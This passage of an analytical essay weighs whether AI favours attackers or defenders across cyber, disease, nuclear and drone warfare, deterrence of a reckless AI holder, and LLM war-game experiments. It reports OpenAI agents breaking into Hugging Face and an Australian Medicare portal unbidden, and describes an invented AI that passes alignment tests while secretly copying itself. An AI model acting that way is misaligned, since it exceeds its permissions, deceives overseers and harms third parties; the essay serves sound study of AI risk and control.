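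A mistake in the network's set-up made AISI's test easier than intended by letting the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords. AISI had also turned off one of Windows's protections and the models' own safeguards, and no security team was watching. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But the NCSC also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or help from a skilled person could improve it.

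Other tests suggest that an active defence still matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber skills, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the evasion score barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Zero Energy did little to test evasion because it had no active defenders.

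Scores also depend on the software around a model. The consultancy Booz Allen tested several models on a defended network without supporting tools, and only Claude Mythos got all the way through. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that inexpensive software was enough to overturn the ranking from that test.

### Whether AI can repair software faster than it breaks it

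A high attack score doesn't show that attack has the advantage, because the same model might be just as useful to a defender. AISI tested successively stronger attackers against almost unchanged defences. A test of the balance between attack and defence would put attacking and defending AI on the same network and vary both budgets. If a $168 attack always worked against today's defences but failed nine times out of ten against a $168 AI defender, Zero Energy would mostly be evidence that companies needed to buy AI defenders.

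There is much less published evidence on defence. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for security mistakes in a test version of its own research platform. Its staff found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes a similar trial, which the British government ran because tests in artificial environments provide only limited evidence about real systems. AISI's trial shows that defenders can use these models on real systems, but nobody knows how many flaws AISI missed, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula requires that number.

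Defenders have some advantages. A software company can search its own code before selling it, and it may get the best models months before C does. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading models by six to ten months in cyber skills. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI made that comparison before the jump that came with Mythos Preview. AISI expects that open-weight models may match the new cyber abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Defenders may therefore have about a year to use the best models before anyone can download similar ones.

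Fixes also protect only the organisations that install them. Suppose A's AI finds a flaw in hospital software and writes a fix the same day, but a tenth of hospitals take a month to install it. During that month, anyone can study the fix, work out the flaw and attack those hospitals. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems they can't repair, but a hospital may have to keep a ten-year-old scanner running because it can't afford a new one.

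Attackers therefore probably have the advantage in cyber conflict for now, at least against ordinary organisations. It is unclear whether they will keep it once most defenders use AI. A and B have the money and staff to defend their most important systems, so they are likely to become safer sooner than the companies and hospitals their citizens depend on.

### Disease

Biology is the clearest case in which a very weak attacker could do enormous damage, because a small group that could never invade a country might be able to start an epidemic.

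The best direct evidence on whether AI would help an amateur is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use the AI models of mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the main tasks, compared with 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

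The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group finished. It also didn't test trained biologists, who might benefit more from a model because they can already do the practical work. The leading models have improved a great deal since, and C can now download better models than the novices used, so the result may already be out of date as a guide to what C could do.

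Fearon worries more about this kind of attack than about a war between great powers. He notes that attackers who learn to make a chemical or biological agent must still produce and deliver large amounts of it, which brings new difficulties and a greater chance of getting caught. A contagious disease removes some of that protection because it spreads by itself. Fearon is less worried about states, which must fear retaliation and infection among their own people. He doubts that AI could easily design a disease that spares one population, because people's genes and immune systems vary so much.

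The defence depends largely on how soon someone notices an outbreak. Suppose infections double every week, and doctors recognise a new disease when 1,000 people have it. Without any other measures, about 16 million people would have it 14 weeks after doctors recognised it. If better monitoring revealed the outbreak four weeks earlier, about one million would have it 14 weeks after it was recognised.

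AI that designs vaccines faster may not shorten the wait for one by much unless testing and production also get faster. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators authorised it only in December. Testing and production took most of that time. Regulators could approve faster trials, and governments could pay for factories to stand ready, but they would have to decide to do so well before an outbreak.

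Barten and Martin think biology strongly favours attack at present. One future defence they list is a vaccine that spreads from person to person, which could keep up with a fast epidemic. They are unsure whether it would be legal or publicly accepted, since it would vaccinate many people without their consent. Protective masks and cleaner indoor air raise fewer objections and work against many airborne diseases, including ones not yet identified, so they come closer to protecting against every pathogen an attacker could use.

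### Finding submarines and stopping missiles

A state that attacked a nuclear-armed rival could escape nuclear retaliation either by destroying all of the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them or by stopping the ones it did launch. AI might help with both. It could combine readings from thousands of sensors to find submarines that carry nuclear weapons, and it could direct interceptors faster than any person could.

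Fearon doubts that either would be reliable enough. To disarm B, A would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Suppose B keeps four missile submarines at sea, and A has an independent 90% chance of sinking each. A's chance of sinking all four is only 66%. With the payoffs used earlier for a surprise attack, A would need more than a 75% chance of success to make attacking worthwhile. Even if B had no other weapons, that would require a chance of more than 93% against each submarine.

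A can't rehearse the attack, so it also couldn't find out beforehand whether its real chance was 93% or 60%. AI could run better simulations, but Fearon points out that they would rest on many assumptions nobody could check. He draws on work by Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining so much sensor data may be beyond any computer, however intelligent the AI.

If the oceans become easier to search, B has other options, such as moving its submarines to a large lake inside its own territory, where A's anti-submarine forces couldn't follow. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it feared American missile defences. A might instead break into the computers that B uses to send launch orders. Fearon expects nuclear powers to respond by isolating these computers more thoroughly from outside networks. If A only disabled the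 computers, it would still have to destroy B's weapons or overthrow B's government before B restored control.

Missile defence also may not get easier as both sides build more missiles and interceptors. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model of missile attacks on a ship, the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting and the defender fires two at every missile, 4% of the missiles get through, which is four out of 100 or 40 out of 1,000.

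Better AI could make missile interceptors more accurate, but the attacker can respond with cheap decoys. Suppose A has 2,000 interceptors that each hit 95% of the time, and B launches 1,000 warheads. A can fire two interceptors at each warhead, so two or three warheads would get through. If B adds 1,000 decoys that A can't tell from warheads, A has only one interceptor for each object, and about 50 warheads get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever deploy enough interceptors to close every gap, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

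Fearon's argument is persuasive about what A could know before an attack. It is weaker on timing, because he mostly assumes that B will notice the danger and have time to adapt. New submarines take years to build, whereas A's AI might improve in months. But A would also need time to build sensors and weapons and place them where they could find B's forces, and B might see this happening. B's submarines also wouldn't help much if A's AI could brainwash or blackmail B's leaders or the people who control its weapons, and Fearon admits he isn't sure what B could do in that case.

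If B can still retaliate, A's other advantages are worth less than they seem. Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. B can outbid a much richer A if B cares more about the outcome. It would probably care more about its own survival, but perhaps not about a distant island or a share of the seabed. A could therefore keep taking things that B wouldn't risk a nuclear war over, and end up dominant without invading.

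### Armies and drones

Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders in conventional war once both sides have it. Armies that want territory have to cross open ground, where AI-guided weapons can detect and hit them. Ukraine used drones to hold back Russian advances. But a side that gets a new technology first can use it to attack, as Azerbaijan did when drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh, so the time between one side's adoption and the other's also matters.

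Drone swarms may follow the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, helping attackers at first and defenders as the swarms grow. A few hundred cheap drones might overwhelm a warship that has only a few dozen interceptors. With millions of drones on each side, the defender's might fill the air around the ship, because drones can hover, coordinate and each stop several attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

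Hacking could make generals more cautious if both sides are good at it. When a radar fails, B won't know whether A hacked it or it broke down, and A will have the same doubts about its own equipment. Fearon thinks this shared doubt could discourage complicated attacks. If A alone could hack the other side's systems and protect its own, hacking would encourage such attacks.

### When one weak point is enough

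Barten and Martin warn that defeat in one domain may be enough for a takeover, which they call the "single domain theorem". If they are right, the weakest domain matters most. Outside biology, they rate cyber as moderately favouring attack, physical defence as dependent on circumstances, and large-scale persuasion as unclear but perhaps favouring attack. They call these ratings speculative and wrote about half of the post with AI assistance.

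Suppose C has five possible routes to a takeover, and A blocks each with 95% probability. If the routes are independent, A blocks all five only 77% of the time. But A can put several layers of defence on each route. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, one attack in 1,000 gets through, and C's total chance across five such routes is about 0.5%. Layers therefore help a great deal when C has to pass all of them, but they don't protect a route that A has overlooked, and layers that all run on the same AI model might fail together.

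Many successful attacks would also fall short of a takeover. Breaking into B's banks would do terrible damage, but it wouldn't give C control of B's submarines. A disease could kill most of B's people without letting C govern the rest. Perhaps few single attacks would let the attacker rule the survivors, though an attacker who only wanted destruction would have more options.

The legal limits that Barten and Martin describe make a defender's weak points harder to protect. For example, an AI that gained power entirely through persuasion and legal business might never give the police a reason to intervene. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, but that AI might itself threaten citizens' freedom.

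They illustrate their layered defence with an invented AI that passes its alignment tests while secretly spreading copies of itself. Security software detects strange network traffic, a separate monitoring system detects heavy use of computing power, and people shut the AI down. An AI loyal to C would pass the alignment tests more easily, because it really is aligned with its owner. The defence would then depend on outsiders monitoring the AI on computers that C may have a legal right to keep private.

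The law restrains firms more than it restrains A and B, because states write their own laws and routinely break other countries' laws when they spy. If A suspected that C was preparing an attack from abroad, it would worry mainly about how C's host country would react.

### What would reveal a hidden build-up

Herd's scenario of secret robot factories is harder to judge than any of these because the attacker chooses its weapon only after growing strong. Defenders can't prepare for a weapon nobody has thought of, so they would have to notice the factories first.

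C would probably be easiest to notice at two stages. At the start, it has to buy chips, machine tools and robots, and those purchases leave records. Later, when it makes everything itself, there are no more purchase records, but its factories are much larger. They need mines or scrap, generators and cooling, and nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat, which satellites can detect. C has to double its capacity about six times to match what A has today. If each doubling carried a 30% chance of discovery, C would have a 12% chance of completing all six unnoticed.

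Finding an unusual factory would be harder in a world full of new ones. If AI made the economy grow very fast, satellite images might show thousands of robot factories going up each year, most of them making cars or furniture. C might do better to register a company and build its factory openly than to hide it in a desert. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are often identical in function and closely mixed, whereas a nuclear weapons programme needs special facilities that outsiders can recognise. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military AI visibly different, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. C wouldn't follow such a rule, but if everyone else did, inspectors would have fewer sites to check.

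If C doubled every month instead of every year, A and B would have about six months to find it instead of six years. Fast growth would make C's demand for energy and materials more conspicuous, unless C had found a way to produce much more from less of both. Herd's scenario is most dangerous in that case, because the factories could stay small and A and B might see no clear sign of them until the attack.

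A could also be the one hiding the factories. C has to conceal them from the governments of the countries where it builds, whereas A's own government could close the area, classify the purchases and say the heat came from an ordinary military base. B could photograph the site from space but couldn't go inside without A's consent. B might learn more from a disaffected engineer than from a satellite, but it would lose that source once A no longer needed engineers.

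## Whether one reckless actor can be deterred

C has 1% of the world's AI capacity and would lose a long war against A or B. But an attack that will probably fail can still be worth trying for someone with little to lose, so the threats that restrain A and B might not restrain C.

### When an attack pays

As Schaub (2009) explains, a threat deters an attacker only if the attacker expects a worse result from defying it than from complying.

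Suppose C's attack would succeed with probability s. C would gain G if it succeeded, lose L if it failed, and stay where it is now if it held back. C gains on average by attacking when sG is greater than (1 − s)L, or equivalently when s is greater than L/(G + L).

If C would gain 10 from victory and lose 100 from failure, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above about 91%. A ruler with a country, a fortune and a family to lose might be in this position. If C would lose only 1 from failure, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 9%.

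Deterrence by punishment raises L, the loss C would suffer, while deterrence by denial lowers s, C's chance of success. Punishment is limited because A can only take away what C cares about keeping. If all of that adds up to 1, L can't rise above 1 even if A doubles its nuclear arsenal. But if better defences cut s from 12% to 6%, even this C would do better to hold back.

Threats of punishment can't deter someone who wants to die in the attack, a dictator who expects a coup to kill him anyway, or an owner who is sure that nobody will trace the attack to them. Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. There may be very few of them, but threats don't reduce their number.

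C might also be wrong about its chances. If C thinks its attack is 95% likely to succeed when the true figure is 5%, a loss of 100 won't stop it from trying. Defences would still be worth having, since the attack would fail 19 times out of 20.

A and B could also reward C for holding back. Suppose they gave C a share of the wealth from AI, worth 2 to C, which it would lose by attacking. With L still at 1, C would need more than a 27% chance of success, instead of 9%, for an attack to be worthwhile. This might persuade an owner who is poor or frightened, but not one who wants destruction for its own sake.

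States that fight terrorists have long faced the same difficulty. One approach, called triadic deterrence, is to threaten the government that shelters an armed group instead of the group itself, because the government has an army and territory to lose. A could similarly warn C's host country that A would hold it responsible for any attack by C. That helps only if the host can see what C is doing and is strong enough to stop it. Another approach is to wear a group down over the years by defeating it repeatedly, but this doesn't help against an attacker whose first success would be final.

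Denial works only if the defence is ready before the attack. The timing model in *The Polarity Problem* is mostly about attacks by whoever is ahead, but it can also be applied to a follower. If C is 26 weeks behind A and needs eight weeks to prepare an attack, A has 34 weeks to finish its defence. A's lead therefore gives it a good deal of protection against weapons it has already thought of.

### The attacker's dilemma

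A 2026 LessWrong post by someone who works on monitoring AI hardware argues that defenders can have the advantage over attackers, because an attacker usually has to get through a series of steps unnoticed and the defender may need to notice only one. This reverses a common saying in security, that an attacker needs to be lucky only once while the defender has to be lucky every time. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich called the attacker's problem the "intruder's dilemma" in 2009, and the post uses David Bianco's name for it, the "attacker's dilemma".

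Suppose C's plan has ten steps, such as buying chips, building a laboratory and testing a weapon. If the defenders have an independent 20% chance of noticing each step, and the plan fails if they notice any of them, C has about an 11% chance of succeeding. An attacker who would lose 100 by failing won't try, but one who would lose only 1 still will, because the attempt is worthwhile for that attacker when the chance of success is above about 9%. An eleventh step would cut the chance to 8.6% and deter that attacker too.

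The post argues that deterrence works particularly well if larger attacks are easier to detect. Larger attacks leave more traces and involve more people who could expose the plan, as Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance. If 100 people know about a plot and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does so that year. Defenders can also keep their detection abilities secret, so that attackers can't be sure what would be noticed.

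Society also gives people reasons to cooperate. Police punish those who break the law, and employers and friends prefer people with a record of being reliable. The post concludes that many powers could live together without a ruler above them, as long as defence has the advantage and enough of them cooperate. But it accepts that some actors will be uncooperative out of spite, old grievances or a misjudgment of their own interests, and that a large society often can't avoid having them.

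### A cheat who fears exposure

The post's model of an attacker comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell consider people who compute something together without showing each other their private data, as in an electronic vote or auction. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that participants follow the rules while trying to learn what they can, or that they may do anything. Protocols designed for the second case give stronger protection but run more slowly. Aumann and Lindell add a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught. They think this describes many companies, politicians and diplomats.

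Their method catches a cheat with a probability of at least ε, a chosen value they call the deterrence factor. In the basic version, one side sends two encrypted copies of a small program, and the other side picks one at random to open and check. Someone who has tampered with one copy gets caught half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. A cheat who isn't caught may still learn other people's secrets or change the result.

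Aumann and Lindell had to define ε as the chance of detection given an attempt to cheat, because a participant who cheats in one run out of 100 can't be caught in more than 1% of runs, however good the checks are. An inspector who finds nothing in 50 visits has learned little about someone who plans to cheat once.

Suppose C would keep its gain of 10 even if caught, but would then face a penalty. If the penalty is 100, a detection rate just above 10% is enough to deter C. If the penalty is 1, even certain detection isn't enough, because C would still come out 9 ahead. Detection is guaranteed whoever the attacker is, but it deters only attackers who mind being exposed. If C doesn't mind, detection helps only if it comes early enough for somebody to stop the attack.

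### Herd's reply

Seth Herd welcomed the post and thought its logic might hold while AI systems were at about human level, but he didn't think it would hold once they became superintelligent, which he expects to happen soon afterwards. He thinks the argument relies on the unstated assumptions that victims survive an attack, that somebody can punish the attacker, and that defenders can watch everywhere an attacker might prepare.

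An owner of superintelligence could prepare underground or in space, as in Herd's scenario of hidden robot factories, and the AI wouldn't need human accomplices. In the earlier example, a plot known to 100 people had a 63% chance of leaking in a year, but one known only to C would have a 1% chance. Copies of the AI elsewhere would also reduce what C could lose from retaliation. Everything on Herd's list either raises s or lowers L. He allowed one exception, in which the earlier, human-level systems agree that nobody should build superintelligence and help their owners enforce that.

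Herd's point about retaliation is weaker for an obedient AI than for one acting on its own, because backups protect the AI but not its owner. Herd recognises this, but notes that the attacker may care about only a few people. If those people are all in a well-hidden bunker, the threat of retaliation would barely deter the attacker.

His argument about detection is stronger, because the attacker's dilemma weakens as C's machines take over work that once needed suppliers and staff. Defenders would therefore do best to focus on the early steps, although those look most like ordinary business.

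### Knowing whom to punish

Punishment also requires the victim to know who attacked. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and might miss an attack, see one that never happened, or blame the wrong attacker. Since retaliating against an innocent party leaves the defender worse off, the defender retaliates only when it is confident enough.

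C can therefore weaken A's deterrence of B. Suppose A retaliates only if it is at least 60% sure who attacked. B and C are equally likely to attack, and the evidence points to the right attacker 80% of the time and to the other one 20% of the time. When the evidence points to B, A is 80% sure that B did it and retaliates. Now suppose C becomes four times as likely to attack as B. With the same evidence, A is only 50% sure, because C attacks so often that its attacks wrongly traced to B are as common as B's attacks correctly traced to B. A no longer retaliates, so B can attack more safely. In the model, one attacker becoming more aggressive makes all the others more aggressive too, even if they have no other connection.

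Better detection can weaken deterrence if it doesn't also help the defender identify the attacker. Suppose a defender, A, has sensors that detect only B's attacks, so any alarm means B. A then installs better sensors that also detect C's attacks but can't tell the two apart. If B and C attack equally often, an alarm now leaves A 50% sure about each, and A retaliates against neither. Baliga and colleagues find that deterrence always improves if attacks that used to go undetected can now be clearly attributed. They also find that a defender who can commit to a policy in advance deters every attacker more, although the best policy may involve retaliating less when the evidence is ambiguous.

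Governments have blamed the wrong party for cyberattacks. In 1998 someone broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Investigators initially blamed Iraq and traced the attacks to Abu Dhabi, where an American strike team found only a room full of servers. The attackers were two 16-year-olds in San Francisco and an 18-year-old Israeli. Attackers also mislead investigators on purpose. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics.

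C might even want A to blame B. Baliga and colleagues briefly consider a provocateur like this, who gains when the defender retaliates against someone else. This motive strengthens their results when there are two possible attackers, but its effects are less clear with three or more.

### How long it took to trace two attacks in 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected the July 2026 attack on its systems and ended it within two days with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The company published an account on July 16, five days after the attack began, without knowing who was responsible.

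Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how the two companies identified the attacker. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask about the attack, not yet knowing that its own agents had carried it out. On July 20 it asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised, nine days after the attack began, that both companies were looking at the same incident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced its role the next day.

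An earlier break-in took much longer to come out. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get private data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on September 10, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody opened it for a day and a half, and the prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days.

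Australia made the incident public in late September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also look at why the government's own systems had failed to detect the break-in, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

No principal ordered either attack. OpenAI said of the Australian case that its models took actions it didn't intend, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. So the incidents don't show how often owners will attack each other, or what would deter them. They do provide some evidence about detection and attribution. Hugging Face noticed its attack quickly but learned from OpenAI that OpenAI was responsible, and Australia learned of its break-in only because OpenAI reported it.

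An owner who had ordered the attacks would have kept quiet. The police might still have traced the Hugging Face attack eventually, since the company had reported it to them. Two cases can't establish a typical delay, but a nine-day delay was too long for the threat of punishment to interrupt a two-day attack.

### How risk grows with the number of holders

Even if nearly every holder of powerful AI is responsible, the risk of an attack grows with the number of holders. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance of attacking in any year, and the chances are independent. With n holders, the probability of at least one attack in 20 years is 1 − 0.999^(20n). If defences stop some proportion of attacks, the probability of at least one successful attack falls as follows.

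| Holders | No attacks stopped | 90% stopped | 99% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

With five holders, the chance of a successful attack over the 20 years is about 10%, even if the defences are useless. With 500, about ten attempts are likely and at least one is almost certain. Stopping 99% of them would bring the risk of a successful attack back down to 10%. Allowing only 50 holders and stopping 90% of attacks would have the same result.

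The 0.1% is invented, and real holders wouldn't all be equally likely to attack. Almost all of the risk could come from three or four of the 500. The table would look much the same, but finding those few would reduce the risk far more than cutting the number of holders at random.

Attacks might not be independent either. A war or a financial crash could push several owners to attack at once, and one attack might give others the idea. Defences can also fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone discovers a method that no defence can stop and it spreads to all 500 holders at the start. If defences otherwise stop 99% of attacks, the 20-year risk rises from about 10% to about 19%. But defenders also learn, so the risk could fall over time if the early attacks were small enough to survive.

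Finally, the table counts a raid on a bank and a deadly pandemic as one attack each. If most successful attacks did only local damage, a world with 500 holders could be violent and still last a long time.

### Limiting who holds powerful AI

In the table, cutting the number of holders from 500 to five reduces the risk as much as stopping 99% of attacks. Governments could license the most powerful systems, require companies to guard their model files, and ban the release of files that anyone can run. They would have to act before a dangerous model was released, because nobody can recall files that thousands of people have downloaded.

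Barten and Martin think governments could already block AI projects before deployment fairly easily if they had the political support, which they currently lack. Aligned AI wouldn't do much to change this. Even a very capable defensive AI can't shut down a lawful project if it obeys the law, so somebody still has to persuade legislators.

Limiting the number of holders concentrates power. Everyone else, including most of the world's governments, would depend on the few for medicine, research and defence, and could do little if the few raised their prices or demanded political favours. Each holder might also be more tempted to attack if it had fewer rivals. If each of the five had a 0.5% chance of attacking in a given year instead of 0.1%, the chance of at least one attack over 20 years would be about 39% instead of 10%.

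Small countries would have good reason to reject such an arrangement unless they had some control over it. They could ask for a guaranteed supply of AI services or a vote on how the holders use their AI systems, though the holders could break either promise.

### Watching chips and people

Monitoring computing power would let more people keep using AI while authorities looked for anyone building something dangerous. Epoch AI's estimates for China imply that 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 equaled roughly 250,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A single site with that many would need several hundred megawatts, so C would struggle to hide it if chipmakers recorded their customers and cloud companies checked who was renting from them. Someone with a thousandth as much could easily go unnoticed under the same rules and might still be able to run a stolen model.

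This monitoring would reduce companies' commercial privacy somewhat, since inspectors would learn who was training what. It would affect individuals less, because almost nobody owns thousands of AI chips. But if dangerous systems could run on a few chips, monitoring would have to extend to offices and homes and would become surveillance of people.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers how to protect civilisation if a future invention made mass destruction easy. He identifies two gaps in government. States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, and the world can't reliably solve the gravest problems that require states to cooperate. He argues that humanity stays vulnerable until it closes both gaps, which gives it some reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing. C is an example of the first gap, and a race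 between A and B is an example of the second.

A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* notes that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if there is a biological weapon so powerful that one malicious person could kill billions. Bostrom also says the strength of the case for surveillance depends on how probable that hypothesis is, and he discusses the drawbacks.

Innocent people would bear much of the burden of monitoring. Suppose authorities monitor ten million AI users, ten of whom are planning an attack. If the system catches nearly all of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, it will flag about 10,000 innocent people, and only about one suspect in 1,000 will be guilty. Most people might accept this if a flag only leads an investigator to look at some purchase records. But if it leads to arrest, or cuts someone off from the AI they need for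 work, the system would do great harm even when it worked as designed. Whoever ran it could also use it against political opponents.

### Joint enforcement

If A and B agreed that C was dangerous, they could use their combined 99% of the world's AI capacity to stop it. Getting them to agree is harder. Suppose the effort and risk of raiding C's data centre came to 4 units, and the raid would spare A and B 3 units of harm each. Neither would do it alone, because it would bear 4 units to avoid 3. If they shared the effort and risk equally, each would come out 1 unit ahead. But if C threatened only A, B would have no reason to contribute and might even prefer to leave C alone.

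They would also need to agree on the evidence. After a disguised attack, A might believe that C was a front for B, and each might suspect the other of inventing a threat as an excuse to enter a third country. Shared investigators and a hotline would help. If they also agreed in advance on a list of what would justify a raid, they would have less to argue about in a crisis.

Enforcement raises legal problems too. Barten and Martin point out that a government could lawfully do more with an aligned AI than the company that built it could. A defensive AI that broke the law might provoke such a strong public reaction that it would have to seize power to keep operating. They also suggest that an AI that takes over the functions of a state might need its own democratic mandate.

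Joint enforcement would reduce the danger from C by putting everyone else at the mercy of A and B. If those two decided who counted as reckless, they could treat an inconvenient competitor like a terrorist. An independent court could review their decisions, but it couldn't make A and B obey.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

AI developers could also build systems that obey their owners only within the law, which Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars call law-following AI. C could still tell its AI to run a business or write software, but the AI would refuse to break into a power station or make a biological weapon, just as some of the people a criminal needs refuse to help.

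Such a system is no longer strictly intent-aligned, since it may refuse its principal's instructions. It is easier to specify than a fully value-aligned AI, because societies already have laws, courts and ways of settling what a law means. It also requires much less surveillance than monitoring every user would, as long as the AI doesn't report its owner to the police when it refuses.

But C can choose a different AI or modify the one it has. Suppose 95% of the 500 holders use law-following systems that never help with an attack, and the other 25 don't. If those 25 are no more dangerous than the rest, the chance of an attack in 20 years falls from near certainty to about 39%. But holders planning an attack are the most likely to remove the restriction, and if all the dangerous holders are among the 25, the risk doesn't fall at all. Law-following AI therefore works best together with limits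 on who can get a powerful model's files, because C can't remove the refusals if it can only rent AI from a company that keeps the files.

C could also divide an illegal plan into tasks that look legal, and give each to a separate copy of the AI. One copy would order laboratory equipment, another would design a ventilation system, and a third would find a remote building. To recognise the plan, the AI or its supplier would need to see all of these requests together, which would again reduce users' privacy. A patient owner might not need to break the law.

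Some laws are also unjust, and an AI that followed every local law would refuse to help a journalist publish what a dictator had banned. Developers could limit the rule to a few serious crimes that nearly every country forbids, such as mass killing and attacks on essential services. They would still have to decide whose law applied when C lived in one country, rented computers in a second and attacked a third.

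Law-following AI also does much less to restrain A and B, which write their own laws. If A's government authorised an attack on B, A's AI would have no reason under A's law to refuse. International law forbids most such attacks, but it would restrain A's AI only if A let the AI treat it as binding even when A's government said otherwise.

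## How AI agents playing rival sides behave in experiments

Two AI agents can come into conflict because each is loyal to its own side, as when two states want the same island. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning agents with different actors isn't enough to prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge.

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" sorts the ways groups of agents fail into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but get in each other's way, like two delivery robots that each wait for the other to go through a door. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they ought to compete.

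Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Two of them, private information and promises that nobody can trust, also appear in Fearon's account of why states fight. Competition can select for aggressive agents, and agents that keep adapting to each other can set off feedback loops. Mistakes can spread through a network of agents, a group can develop abilities or goals that none of its members has, and attackers gain new ways to break in.

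### Eight nations run by one model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early war game between language models. Each run had eight invented nations, all played by the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, the nations exchanged messages and chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each run opened with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. Five models each played all three openings ten times, making 150 runs.

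The table shows the most violent actions as a share of all actions when the game opened calmly. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to be safe and follow instructions.

| Model | Violent but not nuclear | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.03% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% |

Rivera and colleagues report that all five models escalated, but a model can escalate by their measure without using violence. To calculate an escalation score, they subtract 2 points for a peaceful act such as a trade deal, and add 4 for posturing, 12 for a non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. It therefore takes six peaceful acts to cancel one non-violent escalation. GPT-4's score was clearly positive in the calm opening, even though it used no violence. GPT-3.5 escalated the most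 of the four models with safety training, and its average score rose from about 10 to 26 over the 14 days.

The arms race is more worrying. Every model built up armed forces in every starting scenario, even though the game allowed disarmament and rewarded it with greater political stability. This resembles a security dilemma, although the nations' descriptions gave some of them conflicting goals from the start, which may also explain the buildup.

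### Nuclear crises between newer models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models lead two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two models and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move and announced what they intended to do. They then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and the rival couldn't tell that this was an accident.

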